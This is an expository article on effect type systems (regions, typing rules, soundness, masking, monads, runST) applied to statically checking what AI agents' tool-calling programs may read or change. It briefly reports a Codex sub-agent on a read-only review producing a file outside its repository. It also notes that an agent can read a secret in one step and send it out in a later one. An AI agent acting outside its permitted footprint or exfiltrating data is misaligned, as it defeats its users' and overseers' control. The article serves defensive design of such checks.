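# Effect types for the actions of AI agents: effect systems, monads, handlers and open-ended tools

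## Why give an agent's tool calls a type that lists their effects?

An effect system extends a programming language's type system. An ordinary type describes the value that code returns, such as a number or a string. An effect system also lists the code's effects, which are the things it may do besides returning that value, such as reading a file, writing one or sending a message. David Gifford and John Lucassen built the first effect systems in the 1980s. Java has a similar but narrower feature, which requires methods to declare certain exceptions they may throw. In 2026 several research groups applied effect systems to AI agents. An agent acts on files, mailboxes and networks through program calls, and a type that lists effects might let a machine check those calls before any of them runs.

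### Tool calls and their schemas

An agent here is a large language model running in a loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) examines a research prototype whose loop is 18 lines of code. On each pass, a trusted program called the host sends the model a context containing standing instructions, the task and a record of earlier steps. The model either signals that it is finished or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the host runs the tool, adds the output to the record and starts the next pass. Because the model only produces text, the host has to carry out its requests on real files, networks and services.

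A tool call is one such request: the name of a tool and some arguments, usually in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which servers offer tools to agents. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server describes each tool with a name, a description for human readers, a schema for the arguments and, if its developers wish, a schema for the result. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, carries a copy of the reference file server's code, and its tool for writing files looks roughly like this in JSON:

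```json
{
  "name": "write_file",
  "description": "Create a new file or completely overwrite an existing file ...",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path":    { "type": "string" },
      "content": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["path", "content"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "content": { "type": "string" } },
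    "required": ["content"]
  }
}
```

The two schemas are types, and a host can use them to throw out a call that lacks a path or has a number where the text should be. But all they establish is that two strings go in and one string comes out. A tool that searched the file at `path` for the phrase in `content` could have exactly the same schemas. The overwriting appears only in the description, which is English prose. Dart, Google's programming-language project, publishes a file server with the same feature: `readFile` and `deleteFile` both take a `path`, and a path is a string either way. (MCP does allow optional hints, such as a flag for read-only tools, though clients must treat them as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted.)

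The introduction to *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an effect-typed agent language, describes a bug report about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A sub-agent, which is an agent that another agent starts for part of a job, was assigned a read-only review of some pending edits to a repository. It called an image generator, and an unrelated picture ended up on disk outside the repository. The repository's files didn't change, so comparing them before and after would not have revealed the problem.

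The original is a user's report on Codex's public issue tracker. In the title, the user suspects prompt injection (hostile text that steers the model) or a corrupted tool call, but a contributor to the project classified it as model behaviour. *Generating unnecessary images*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, gives some support to the contributor's reading. Several users there describe getting unrequested pictures during coding work, and a reply attributes them to a known quirk of GPT-5.2. These are anecdotes, and a stray picture does little harm. But if the image generator's type is "text in, image out", a checker using only that type has no more reason to exclude the generator from a read-only job than to exclude a spelling checker.

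### Footprints and the frame problem

An action's footprint is the set of resources it might read or change. An agent's permitted footprint is the set it is allowed to read or change. "Read-only review" informally describes a permitted footprint. The problem in the Codex case was that the image generator's footprint included resources outside the permitted one.

Footprints address an old problem with specifications, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose the specification of `write_file` requires only that the file at `path` holds `content` after the call. An implementation that writes the file and then deletes every other file on the disk meets that specification. To exclude it, the specification must also cover what stays unchanged, which is almost everything and so too much to list. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. The usual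 remedy in program specification is to list what an action may change and adopt the convention that everything else stays the same. A footprint is such a list, extended to cover what the action may read, and it is useful only because the action reads and changes at most what is listed.

Listing effects has uses besides safety. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives each tool a declared effect, a flag for whether repeating the call is harmless, and patterns for what it reads and writes. A program can use these to prove that a read is redundant, or that two calls can safely run in the same turn (roughly, when neither writes anything the other reads or writes). The flag is separate from the effect because some writes are harmless to repeat, such as cancelling an order, while others are not, such as sending an email. Each tool needs only one label, one flag and one footprint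 pattern. However, the paper uses a simulated world, where the same designers provide the tools and the declarations, and an agent that connects to a stranger's server doesn't have that advantage.

The running example is a repository assistant that reads a code repository and writes a report to an output folder. It can also call a mail tool and a shell (a tool that runs any command the operating system accepts), because the same installation serves other jobs.

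| Tool | Takes | Returns | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_repo` | a path | text | read repo |
| `write_out` | a file name, text | nothing | write out |
| `send_mail` | an address, text | nothing | send mail |
| `shell` | a command | text | almost anything |

The names `repo` and `out` stand for groups of files, called regions. The assistant's permitted footprint is "read repo, write out". The narrow tools matter because the general `write_file` above accepts any path, and without more information about that path, a checker could only give the tool the effect "write anywhere".

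### When the action is a program

If the assistant makes one JSON call at a time, none of this needs a type system, because the host can keep a list of two permitted tools and refuse calls to any others. The case for types is stronger when the model writes code.

In code-as-action, the model replies with a short program that calls several tools, and the host runs it. In an example from *LACUNA* (2026), a user asks the agent to remind Alice about the team sync but doesn't give the time. The model writes a snippet that searches a memory tool for the meeting, takes the first hit and puts it in the body of an email. A compiler checks both calls against the functions' signatures. With JSON calls, the model would have had to request the search, read the result and then request the email.

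The typed-code proposals are aimed at agents that call tools by writing code, a practice that is growing but isn't yet the norm. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) traces the practice to CodeAct, a 2024 system by Wang and colleagues in which code did better than JSON on tasks with several tools, mostly where calls ran in parallel or built on one another. The same paper describes JSON calling as still the dominant interface in deployed systems.

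*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) ran robot agents on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the model either writing blocks of code or calling tools in the ordinary way. A block of code performed 2.1 physical steps on average, such as moves, grasps and gripper commands, against 0.65 for a model call with ordinary tool calling. About 45% of the blocks performed two or more steps, while only 45 of 18,585 ordinary model calls ran two acting tools together. In 19% of the blocks, one action depended on the result of an earlier one, so the model had committed to the later action before seeing that result. Robotics is very different from work on code repositories, but in both settings a checker for agents that write code has to judge a program with branches and loops, some of which may never run.

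### Checking before running

A type is a classification of values that determines which operations make sense on them. A function type A → B describes code that takes an A and returns a B. An effect system writes the effects after an exclamation mark, so `write_out` gets the type

(name, text) → nothing ! {write out}

and a function with an empty list after the mark does nothing except compute its result.

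A static check examines a program's text without running it. A runtime check waits until the program attempts something and then allows or stops it. Most protections on deployed agents are of the runtime kind. Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, asks the user before it edits files outside the workspace or runs commands that need the network, and it has a read-only mode. Here is a program the repository assistant might produce, in Python:

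```python
report = ""
for path in ["README.md", "src/main.py"]:
    if "TODO" in read_repo(path):
        report += path + "\n"
write_out("report.txt", report)
if report == "":
    send_mail("lead@example.com", "Nothing to report")
```

A static checker adds up the effects of all the calls, including those inside the loop and the branches, and gets {read repo, write out, send mail}. That set exceeds the permitted footprint, so the checker rejects the program before it opens any file. The model can then retry without the last two lines. Under a runtime check, the same program starts. If either file contains a TODO, the program finishes normally and nobody learns that it contained a mail call. If neither does, the host stops it at the final line, after it has written the report. Stopping there does little harm when the program has only written a report, but it would be worse if the program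 had moved half of a directory.

The static checker has also rejected a program that, on many repositories, would have sent nothing. This is over-approximation, which means the list includes everything the program does and may include things it never does. Some over-approximation is unavoidable, since no procedure can decide for every program whether a given line will run. A checker must therefore sometimes list too many effects or too few, and listing too many preserves the guarantee that the program has at most the listed effects. As a result, some harmless programs are sent back for revision, and whether agents can tolerate this is an empirical question.

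*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) shows that even a plain type can rule out effects. In the programming language Haskell, any function that performs input or output has `IO` in its result type, and so does every program that uses the function. If the developer asks the agent for a program of type `Int`, a bare integer, a program that runs a shell command has the wrong type and never starts.

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise several objections to the runtime defences. Rules that match paths or commands are too coarse to account for context, and users tire of confirmation prompts and stop paying attention to them. An agent can also read a secret in one step and send it away in a later one, with each step permitted. A bare list of effects doesn't prevent this either, since an agent allowed {read repo, send mail} may mail the repository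 to anyone. The repository assistant avoids this only because its permitted footprint contains no way of sending. If an agent needs both to read and to send, the types must also track which data goes where.

Effects get harder to see when code travels. A closure is a function bundled with the variables it uses from the place where the programmer defined it:

```python
save = lambda text: write_out("report.txt", text)
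```

The closure `save` has the ordinary type text → nothing. Any code that receives `save` can write to the output folder, even though its own text never mentions `write_out`. Tan and colleagues list closures, along with callbacks and tool registries that change while the program runs, among the places where agent frameworks hide behaviour, so that a caller cannot tell from parameter and return types what a workflow may do. An effect type, text → nothing ! {write out}, shows the effect wherever the closure is passed.

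Odersky and colleagues attach the list of effects differently, through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable value that a program must hold to perform a given effect. In their version of Scala, a closure that writes to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `f` is the capability and `Unit` means that the closure returns no useful value. A program with a capability for the output folder but none for mail cannot send mail, provided that the language has no loophole for obtaining one.

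All of this depends on soundness, the theorem that a program accepted by the checker performs no effect outside its declared set. Without soundness, the list of effects is just a comment. The theorem always has premises. Odersky and colleagues have to trust the compiler, the capability library and the runtime that executes the code. The proofs by Tan and colleagues assume that the host's own operations produce no unreported effects. If `write_out` secretly uploads a copy of every report to its vendor, the assistant's program still passes the check and the theorem remains true, but the report has leaked. The shell poses a different problem, because its declaration in the table is accurate and any program that mentions it fails the check.

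## How does an effect system work out what a program may read or change?

In *Integrating Functional and Imperative Programming*, Gifford and Lucassen (1986) proposed using effects to find the parts of a program that a compiler can safely rearrange to make it run faster. If no expression in a program has side effects, any two expressions can be evaluated in either order, or at the same time on two processors, without changing the answer. Most programs do have side effects, so the compiler can safely rearrange only the parts it knows to be independent.

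In his doctoral thesis, *Types and Effects*, Lucassen (1987) surveyed the ways compilers estimated effects and found that they all required knowing in advance which procedure calls which. No compiler can work that out in general once programs pass procedures around as values, because the call `f(x)` runs whatever procedure has ended up in `f`. Lucassen therefore wrote a procedure's effects into its type. A procedure keeps its type when it is passed as a parameter, stored in a data structure or used in a separately compiled file, so the information about its effects stays with it.

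### Regions

The 1986 system had a small, fixed set of effects. Lucassen's thesis and *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) made effects more specific by defining each one as an action paired with the region where it happens. The actions on memory are reading, writing and allocating (setting aside a new location). Code that increments a counter stored in region `r` has the effects {read r, write r}.

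Lucassen first considered using memory addresses, variable names or data types to specify where an effect happens. Most memory addresses are unknown until the program runs. Variable names are available earlier, but two names can refer to one location, and one name can refer to a new location each time a function runs. Different data types can share storage. For example, a programmer may build a table on top of an array, so that a write to the table also changes the array. Before running two writes in parallel, a compiler must know that their types never share storage, but conventional type checkers can confirm only that types match.

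A region is only a label that the programmer chooses when allocating a location, and the label becomes part of the location's type. Regions with different names contain separate sets of locations, however the program later names or passes those locations.

Files raise the same difficulties. A path such as `"src/" + name` has no fixed value until the program runs, and two paths can lead to the same file through a link, so the repository assistant's tools have effects on `repo` and `out` instead of on paths. The host has to make sure that the two are separate. If `out` is a folder inside the repository, a program with the effect {write out} can change the repository.

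### The typing rules

The checker's conclusions are type-and-effect judgements of the form Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε. This means that the expression e has type τ and at most the effects in the set ε, under the assumptions Γ, which list the types of the names in scope. Six rules, simplified from Lucassen's, are enough for a small language. In these rules, λx. e is the function that takes x and returns e.

```
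Variable       given     Γ lists x : τ
               conclude  Γ ⊢ x : τ ! ∅

Function       given     Γ, x : τ₁ ⊢ e : τ₂ ! ε
               conclude  Γ ⊢ λx. e : (τ₁ → τ₂ ! ε) ! ∅

Application    given     Γ ⊢ e₁ : (τ₁ → τ₂ ! ε) ! ε₁
                         Γ ⊢ e₂ : τ₁ ! ε₂
               conclude  Γ ⊢ e₁ e₂ : τ₂ ! ε₁ ∪ ε₂ ∪ ε

Let            given     Γ ⊢ e₁ : τ₁ ! ε₁
                         Γ, x : τ₁ ⊢ e₂ : τ₂ ! ε₂
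               conclude  Γ ⊢ let x = e₁ in e₂ : τ₂ ! ε₁ ∪ ε₂

Conditional    given     Γ ⊢ e₁ : bool ! ε₁
                         Γ ⊢ e₂ : τ ! ε₂
                         Γ ⊢ e₃ : τ ! ε₃
               conclude  Γ ⊢ if e₁ then e₂ else e₃ : τ ! ε₁ ∪ ε₂ ∪ ε₃

Sub-effecting  given     Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε  and  ε ⊆ ε′
               conclude  Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε′
```

Looking up a variable has no effect, because a variable's value never changes in this language. Changeable data is stored in locations, which a program accesses through explicit operations that have their own rules. Reading a location in region `r` adds {read r} to the set of effects, and writing and allocating work the same way.

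Effect systems differ most from ordinary type systems in their rule for functions. Defining a function doesn't run its body, so the definition has an empty effect set. The rule records the body's effects on the arrow in the function's type, and Lucassen called these latent effects. Calling the function does run the body, so the application rule adds the latent effects to the effects of working out which function to call and what its argument is.

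Because a function's effects are written on the arrow in its type, the checker can count them wherever the function is called, even in code that received it as a parameter. If the checker counted them at the definition instead, a program that defined a function and never used it would be assigned effects it never has. More seriously, code that received the function as a parameter and called it would appear to have no effects. *Modal Effect Types* (Tang, White and colleagues, 2025) still describes annotated arrows as the traditional design, although its own system moves effects off the arrow.

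The let rule follows from the function and application rules, at least in this simple setting. The expression `let x = e₁ in e₂` behaves like the function λx. e₂ applied to e₁, and those two rules give that application the same set of effects as the let rule, ε₁ ∪ ε₂.

### Checking the repository assistant

For an agent's program, Γ starts with the types of the tools:

```
read_repo : text → text ! {read repo}
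write_out : (text, text) → nothing ! {write out}
send_mail : (text, text) → nothing ! {send mail}
```

The checker doesn't look inside the tools. It takes these types as given, much as Lucassen's rules take the effects of reading and writing memory as given. Here is a program that copies a file from the repository into a report:

```
let t = read_repo "README.md" in
write_out ("report.txt", t)
```

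And here is the derivation of its effects, with Γ′ standing for Γ plus the assumption t : text:

```
1  Γ  ⊢ read_repo : (text → text ! {read repo}) ! ∅               variable
2  Γ  ⊢ "README.md" : text ! ∅                                    constant
3  Γ  ⊢ read_repo "README.md" : text ! {read repo}                application, 1 and 2
4  Γ′ ⊢ write_out : ((text, text) → nothing ! {write out}) ! ∅    variable
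5  Γ′ ⊢ ("report.txt", t) : (text, text) ! ∅                      constant, variable
6  Γ′ ⊢ write_out ("report.txt", t) : nothing ! {write out}       application, 4 and 5
7  Γ  ⊢ the whole program : nothing ! {read repo, write out}      let, 3 and 6
```

The assistant's permitted footprint is {read repo, write out}. The set on line 7 is no larger, so the host accepts the program.

Now suppose the model also mails the text to someone:

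```
let t = read_repo "README.md" in
let done = write_out ("report.txt", t) in
send_mail ("lead@example.com", t)
```

The application rule gives the last line {send mail}. The inner let then has {write out, send mail}, and the whole program has {read repo, write out, send mail}. Of the six rules, only the function rule can produce a smaller set than it was given, and this program defines no functions. So no derivation fits the permitted footprint, and the host rejects the program. (Lucassen's full language can drop an effect on memory that nothing outside the expression can observe, but this doesn't apply to sending an email.) The checker computes a set for each part of the program, so it can also report to the model which call to remove.

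A program can mention a forbidden tool and still pass:

```
let alert = λm. send_mail ("lead@example.com", m) in
write_out ("report.txt", "finished")
```

The function `alert` has the latent effect {send mail}, but nothing calls it, so the program's effects are just {write out}. A filter that searched for the word `send_mail` would have rejected this program. The effect system would accept it even if `alert` used the shell.

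The host has to check the type of the program's result as well as its effects, or accept only plain data as a result. If the program's last line were `alert`, its effect set would be empty, but its result would be a function that sends mail if the host later calls it.

### A branch that never runs

In the next program, `()` is the only value of type nothing:

```
let debug = false in
let done = write_out ("report.txt", "finished") in
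if debug then send_mail ("dev@example.com", "finished") else ()
```

This program never sends mail, but the host still rejects it. The rule for conditionals combines the effects of both branches regardless of the condition's value, so the program's effect set is {write out, send mail}.

Lucassen called his version of this rule "rather conservative" because it treats a conditional as if both branches always ran. A more precise checker could detect that `debug` is false and ignore the branch that never runs, but not if `debug` came from a configuration file in the repository. Lucassen decided that effects should not depend on values known only at run time. He mentioned an extension in which a conditional has a conditional effect, but didn't pursue it.

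Here the model can delete the dead branch and resubmit. But if the mail call does run on some inputs and the task needs it there, the permitted footprint is too small for the task, and no rewriting of the program will help.

### Soundness

Talpin and Jouvelot (1992), in *Polymorphic type, region and effect inference*, prove soundness for a language like Lucassen's. They have each run of a program produce a trace, which is a record of every location the program allocates, reads or writes. In slightly simplified form, their theorem is:

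Suppose Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε, and the names in scope hold values of the types that Γ gives them. Suppose also that running e finishes with a value v and a trace f. Then v has type τ, and whenever f includes a read of a location in region r, ε contains read r. The same holds for writes and allocations.

The proof is by induction on the length of the run, with a case for each kind of expression. Looking up a variable or defining a function leaves an empty trace, so there is nothing to check. For a call, the program works out which function to call, then works out the argument, and then runs the function's body. By induction, the traces of the first two steps stay within ε₁ and ε₂. The function's type has ε on its arrow, so its body passed the check with the set ε, and by induction the body's trace stays within ε. The whole trace therefore stays within ε₁ ∪ ε₂ ∪ ε, the set in the application rule.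 In a conditional, only one branch runs, and its trace stays within the rule's set because that set includes the effects of both branches.

Most of the technical work is in defining what it means for a value to have a type. A recursive function is stored with the names it uses, including its own, so checking its type by first checking everything it contains would never end. Talpin and Jouvelot therefore use the largest relation between values and types that is consistent with the rules, a standard device for circular definitions.

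Their theorem covers only runs that finish. A host may want to stop an agent's program after a minute and know what it could have done by then. Lucassen's approach suits this case better, because he describes a run as a series of small steps. He argues that no step adds to the remaining program's effect set, and that a finished program's effect set is empty. If every step also acts only within the set current at that moment, a program stopped halfway has stayed within its original set. Lucassen warns, however, that he only sketches many of his proofs.

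For an agent, the names in scope include the tools, so the theorem's second condition assumes that no tool does anything its type doesn't list.

### Unchanged state and reordering

Suppose a program's effect set doesn't contain write r. By soundness, everything that was in region r before the run is still there and unchanged afterwards, unless something else changed it in the meantime. This is how an effect set deals with the frame problem. If a host accepts a program with the effects {read repo, write out}, the program won't change the repository, the user's mailbox or any region other than `out`. There is no such assurance for `out` itself, where the program may overwrite last week's report or write an empty one.

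If the set doesn't contain read r, the contents of r don't affect what the program does, so someone could replace every file in r beforehand without changing the outcome.

A compiler can use these facts to check whether two expressions interfere. Lucassen says that they interfere if one may write a location that the other may read or write. If they don't interfere, the compiler can run them in either order or at the same time without changing the program's meaning. Two calls to `read_repo` pass this test, and so do a call to `read_repo` and a call to `write_out`. Expressions that fail the test may still be safe to reorder. For example, two calls to `write_out` fail even if one writes `a.txt` and the other `b.txt`, because both have the effect {write out}, which doesn't record which file is written.

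It also assumes that both expressions finish and that nothing else is running. If the first expression runs forever or crashes, the order determines whether the second takes effect. Lucassen describes two expressions that write to different locations while a third computation reads both. Reordering the writes can make the third computation read a combination of values that it should never have read. Similarly, a user watching an assistant's output folder could see a combination of files that should never have appeared together.

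### What FX-87 measured

FX-87 was a full programming language with an effect system of this kind. In *FX-87 Performance Measurements*, Hammel and Gifford (1988) tested how much parallelism the compiler could find. They compiled five programs for a simulated machine that starts each operation as soon as its inputs are ready. As a baseline, they also compiled each program with the effect information switched off, which forced procedure calls to run one after another.

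Three of the programs had no side effects. Computing the tenth Fibonacci number took about 1,200 time steps in sequence and about 110 in parallel, because the function calls itself twice and neither call has to wait for the other. The factorial function gained almost nothing, since each multiplication needs the result of the previous one. The other two programs had side effects, which made them the real test. An interpreter for the language Scheme ran 1.7 times as fast as its baseline, and a program that aligns DNA sequences ran 3.7 to 5.4 times as fast, depending on how Hammel and Gifford compiled it. They considered these figures optimistic, because the simulated machine could perform any number of operations at once and communicated instantly.

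The DNA program also showed a drawback of regions. It fills in a matrix, and each cell depends only on three neighbours, so all the cells on a diagonal could be computed at the same time. But the whole matrix belonged to one region, so the compiler had to treat a write to any cell as interfering with reads and writes of every other cell, and it kept the updates in sequence. A version in ID, a functional language that tracked each cell separately as the program ran, took 667 time steps on the same simulator, compared with 10,145 for the ordinary parallel version in FX-87. The host has the same problem with two reports in `out`.

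Interest in using effects for parallelism has since returned. *Effect Inference for Deterministic Parallelism* (Faxén, 2008) sketched a new system of this kind when multicore processors were becoming more common.

### Inferring effects

An agent's model writes ordinary code, and having to annotate every function with its effects would be a nuisance. Lucassen conceded that regions had added to the burden of writing declarations, though he expected compilers to take over much of it. Talpin and Jouvelot's system removes this burden by computing types, regions and effects from a program with no annotations.

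The checker treats each unknown effect set as a variable in a system of constraints. Suppose a function `log` writes a line to `out` and then calls itself on the remaining lines. The checker puts an unknown set α on the arrow in its type and goes through the body. The write requires α to contain the effect `write out`. The recursive call requires α to contain α, which is always true. The smallest solution is α = {`write out`}.

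Sub-effecting makes any superset of a correct effect set for `log` correct too, so a program has many valid effect sets. The host should compare the smallest one with the permitted footprint. If even that set exceeds the footprint, no derivation under these rules would have fitted, and the host knows it isn't rejecting the program merely because inference chose a needlessly large set. Talpin and Jouvelot prove that their algorithm finds the smallest set, along with the most general type.

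Sub-effecting also lets more programs through. Consider a program that chooses between two functions:

```
let note = if verbose then λm. write_out ("log.txt", m) else λm. () in
note "finished"
```

The conditional rule requires both branches to have the same type, but the two functions have different types because one has the latent effect {write out} and the other has none. An earlier system by Jouvelot and Gifford rejected such programs. Sub-effecting lets the checker enlarge the effect set of the second function's body from ∅ to {write out} before applying the function rule, so the two types agree.

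A language like ML allows a let-bound name to have several types, so a name bound to the function λx. x can be used on both numbers and text. But if a changeable location could have several types, a program could store a number in it and read the number back as text. The 1992 system prevents this by allowing several types only where the form of the expression guarantees that it allocates nothing, which excludes some harmless programs. In their 1994 work, Talpin and Jouvelot instead used the inferred effects to decide when a name may have several types.

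When the locations are in memory, the checker must infer regions too. If one name might refer to either of two locations, the checker has to put both in the same region, but it merges as few locations as it can. The repository assistant doesn't need this step because the types of its tools fix `repo` and `out`. In such a program, only the tools need hand-written effect declarations.

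## When can a side effect safely be left out of a program's type?

The six typing rules above assign memory effects to a function that uses a temporary counter and to every program that calls it. Callers cannot detect the counter, so these effects only clutter the type. Encapsulation means leaving an effect out of a type because nothing outside the computation can observe it, and the hard part is checking that this condition holds.

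### The masking rule

Lucassen encapsulated effects one region at a time and called this masking. Benton, Kennedy and colleagues (2007), in *Relational Semantics for Effect-Based Program Transformations with Dynamic Allocation*, give a compact version of the rule, which looks like this in the notation used so far:

```
Masking        given     Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε
                         r appears neither in Γ nor in τ
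               conclude  Γ ⊢ e : τ ! (ε without its effects on r)
```

Only the part of Γ that e uses matters. In the next program, `new r 0` allocates a location in region `r` holding 0, `get` reads a location and `set` writes one. Each step's effects are on the right.

```
let n = new r 0 in                            {allocate r}
let t = read_repo "README.md" in              {read repo}
let u = if contains (t, "TODO")
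        then set (n, get n + 1) else () in    {read r, write r}
get n                                         {read r}
```

The whole program has the effects {allocate r, read r, write r, read repo}. The name `n` exists only inside the program, so its type, `ref r number`, isn't in the whole program's Γ. The result type, `number`, doesn't contain `r` either. The checker can therefore drop the three effects on `r`, which leaves {read repo}. It must keep `read repo` because `repo` appears in Γ, in the latent effect of the tool `read_repo`.

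The checker also can't mask the last line's effect in isolation, because the assumptions there include `n`, whose type contains `r`. If the checker treated `get n` as pure, a compiler could move it ahead of the `set`, and the program would return 0 every time.

Masking makes the soundness theorem from the previous section false as stated, because the program above writes to `r` but its type no longer includes that write. Lucassen replaced the theorem with a weaker one: an expression touches only regions listed in its effects and regions that are accessible only within the expression. He argued that the weaker theorem is just as useful to the compiler, because effects on a private region can't interfere with anything outside it.

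### How a counter leaks

If the program ended with `n` instead of `get n`, its result would have the type `ref r number`. The region `r` would then appear in the result type, so the checker would keep the effects. They must stay in the type because each run creates a new counter. If the type left them out, a compiler could replace two runs with one, and two parts of a larger program that each needed their own counter would share one.

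A counter can also leak when the result contains no reference. Benton and colleagues give an example that returns two functions, one to read the counter and one to increase it:

```
let n = new r 0 in
(λu. get n,  λu. set (n, get n + 1))
```

Anyone who receives this pair can use the counter. The leak is visible in the latent effects because the first function has the type `nothing → number ! {read r}`, which puts `r` in the result type after all.

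Some harmless programs also fail the test. Benton and colleagues describe a function that adds one to a number and remembers its last argument and answer, so that it needn't recompute the answer if it gets the same argument again. From outside, it behaves exactly like a function that only adds one. They also describe a function that returns the argument from its previous call, so calling it twice with 5 can give two different answers. Both functions have the type number → number ! {read r, write r}. A rule that looks only at types can't accept one and reject the other, so the checker has to keep the effects of both.

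Lucassen's `EXTEND` construct is a partial remedy for programs that build a data structure privately, such as a circular list, and then pass it to the rest of the program. It lets the program work in a temporary region and merges that region into a permanent one at the end. The checker drops all the reads and writes and records only an allocation in the permanent region.

Lucassen also considered but rejected a region called `UNIVERSE` that would contain every other region. If a program could relabel a reference in `r` as a reference in `UNIVERSE`, the name `r` would disappear from the reference's type, but the program could still use the reference. The checker would then have to keep anything labelled `UNIVERSE` from entering or leaving a masked expression, which he thought would make the label much less useful.

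### Monads

Haskell programmers encapsulate effects with monads. Eugenio Moggi proposed monads around 1990 as a mathematical account of effects, and Philip Wadler developed them into a way of writing programs. A monad has a type M a for computations that yield an a when they run, and two operations:

```
return : a → M a
bind   : M a → (a → M b) → M b
```

The computation `return 3` has no effects and yields 3. The computation `bind m f` runs `m`, passes its result to `f`, and then runs the computation that `f` returns. A value of type `M a` is more like a script than an action, so a program can store it, copy it or never run it.

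For a program with changeable memory, M a can be an ordinary function that takes the current state S and returns a result along with a new state:

```
M a       =  S → (a, S)
return x  =  λs. (x, s)
bind m f  =  λs. let (x, s′) = m s in f x s′
```

Here `return` leaves the state unchanged, and `bind` passes the state left by `m` to the next computation. Every monad must also satisfy three laws. The first two are that putting `return` before or after a computation changes nothing. The third is that a chain of three computations gives the same result whether the first two or the last two are grouped together.

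Neither operation turns an M a into an a. If `read_repo` has the type text → M text, a program can't pass its result directly to a function that expects text. It has to use `bind`, and the combined computation also has an M in its type. This keeps effects visible, but even a function that only uses a private counter has an M in its type unless the language provides a way to remove it.

### How `runST` keeps references in

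Launchbury and Peyton Jones (1994), in *Lazy Functional State Threads*, provided a way out for memory. A computation of type ST s a transforms a state labelled s and yields an a. Its basic operations are:

```
newVar   : a → ST s (MutVar s a)
readVar  : MutVar s a → ST s a
writeVar : MutVar s a → a → ST s ()
```

`MutVar s a` is the type of references to locations that hold an a in the state s, and `()` is Haskell's name for the type nothing. `bind` can join two computations only if they have the same s. To leave the monad, a program calls

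```
runST : (∀s. ST s a) → a
```

which creates an empty state, runs the computation in it, discards the final state and returns the result. The symbol ∀s means "for every s". Its position inside the parentheses means that the argument has to work for every possible label, so the caller can't choose a convenient one.

Suppose a program tries to get a reference out with `runST (newVar True)`:

1. `newVar True` has the type ST s (MutVar s Bool) whatever s is, so the checker can give it the type ∀s. ST s (MutVar s Bool).
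2. `runST` needs an argument of type ∀s. ST s a. Because the ∀ covers only s, a must be one fixed type that is the same for every s.
3. To match, a would have to be MutVar s Bool, which is a different type for each s.
4. No choice of a works, so the checker rejects the program.

The type checker also rejects `runST (readVar v)` when `v` is an existing reference of type `MutVar t Bool`, which belongs to some other state `t`. The computation `readVar v` has type `ST t Bool`, so it works only for `t`, but `runST` requires a computation that works for every `s`.

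These are the same two conditions as in the masking rule. A reference can't escape because s would then appear in the result type, and an outside reference can't be used inside because t is in the assumptions.

`runST` can still return a copy of the data. Launchbury and Peyton Jones wrote a function that fills an array in place and can be used to count how often each item occurs in a list. The function then copies the array into an immutable one whose type doesn't mention `s`, so `runST` can return it.

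They treated input and output as a special case of the same design. `IO a` is short for `ST RealWorld a`, where `RealWorld` is a fixed label for the state of the outside world. The operation `putChar`, which prints a character, has the type `Char -> IO ()`. It works only for the label `RealWorld`, so `runST` can't hide its effect from the type.

### What Timany and colleagues proved

Launchbury and Peyton Jones argued only informally that `runST` is safe on real machines. Moggi and Sabry (2001), in *Monadic Encapsulation of Effects*, proved type soundness for a model in which each `runST` has its own memory. Compilers instead keep everything in one shared memory, the heap, and overwrite it in place, so a mistake in the types could let one computation damage another's data.

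*A Logical Relation for Monadic Encapsulation of State* (Timany, Stefanesco and colleagues, 2018) proves the result for a language with one shared heap. Its State-Independence theorem concerns an expression e of ordinary type that may have a reference x in scope. If e finishes when started in some heap, it also finishes when started in any other heap with any location in place of x. Everything in the starting heap is unchanged at the end, but there may be new locations because e can use `runST` internally.

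They also proved that pure expressions behave as programmers expect. For example, these two programs are interchangeable in any context:

```
let x = e in (x, x)
(e, e)
```

One evaluates e once and the other evaluates it twice. If e could increase a counter that outlived it, the two would differ.

Coq, a program that verifies proofs mechanically, checked all of the roughly 12,500 lines of the development. But the language in the proof evaluates a function's argument before the call, whereas Haskell evaluates it only when its value is needed. The proof's language also has no concurrency, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a host that runs several programs on the same memory at once. Timany and colleagues left both lazy evaluation and concurrency to future work.

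### From effects to monads, and what `IO` loses

In 2003, Wadler and Thiemann, in *The Marriage of Effects and Monads*, showed that effect systems and monads are closely related. They attached an effect set to the monad, so that T ε a is the type of computations that yield an a and have at most the effects ε. A function of type τ₁ → τ₂ ! ε becomes an effect-free function of type τ₁ → T ε τ₂, with τ₁ and τ₂ translated in the same way. The two monad operations become:

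```
return : a → T ∅ a
bind   : T ε a → (a → T ε′ b) → T (ε ∪ ε′) b
```

The typing rules of the previous section follow from these. Variables and function definitions translate to `return`, so they have no effects. A function call e₁ e₂ translates to

```
bind e₁ (λf. bind e₂ (λx. f x))
```

where e₁ and e₂ now stand for their own translations. The inner `bind` gives ε₂ ∪ ε, and the outer one adds ε₁. That is the set ε₁ ∪ ε₂ ∪ ε from the application rule, with one union from each `bind`. Wadler and Thiemann proved that if e has type τ and effects ε in the effect system, its translation has type T ε τ (again with τ translated). They also proved that the translation preserves what programs do.

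They left open whether each effect set could have its own mathematical meaning instead of being a label on a single monad. Orchard, Petricek and Mycroft (2014) gave each set such a meaning in *The semantic marriage of monads and effects*, using a structure they call an indexed monad.

Standard Haskell doesn't have these labels. Wadler and Thiemann point out that it puts all input and output into the single monad `IO`. For the repository assistant, this removes the distinctions that the host needs:

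| Program | Type with effects | Type in Haskell |
|---|---|---|
| copies the README into a report | nothing ! {read repo, write out} | `IO ()` |
| mails the README to someone | nothing ! {read repo, send mail} | `IO ()` |
| runs a shell command | nothing ! {almost anything} | `IO ()` |

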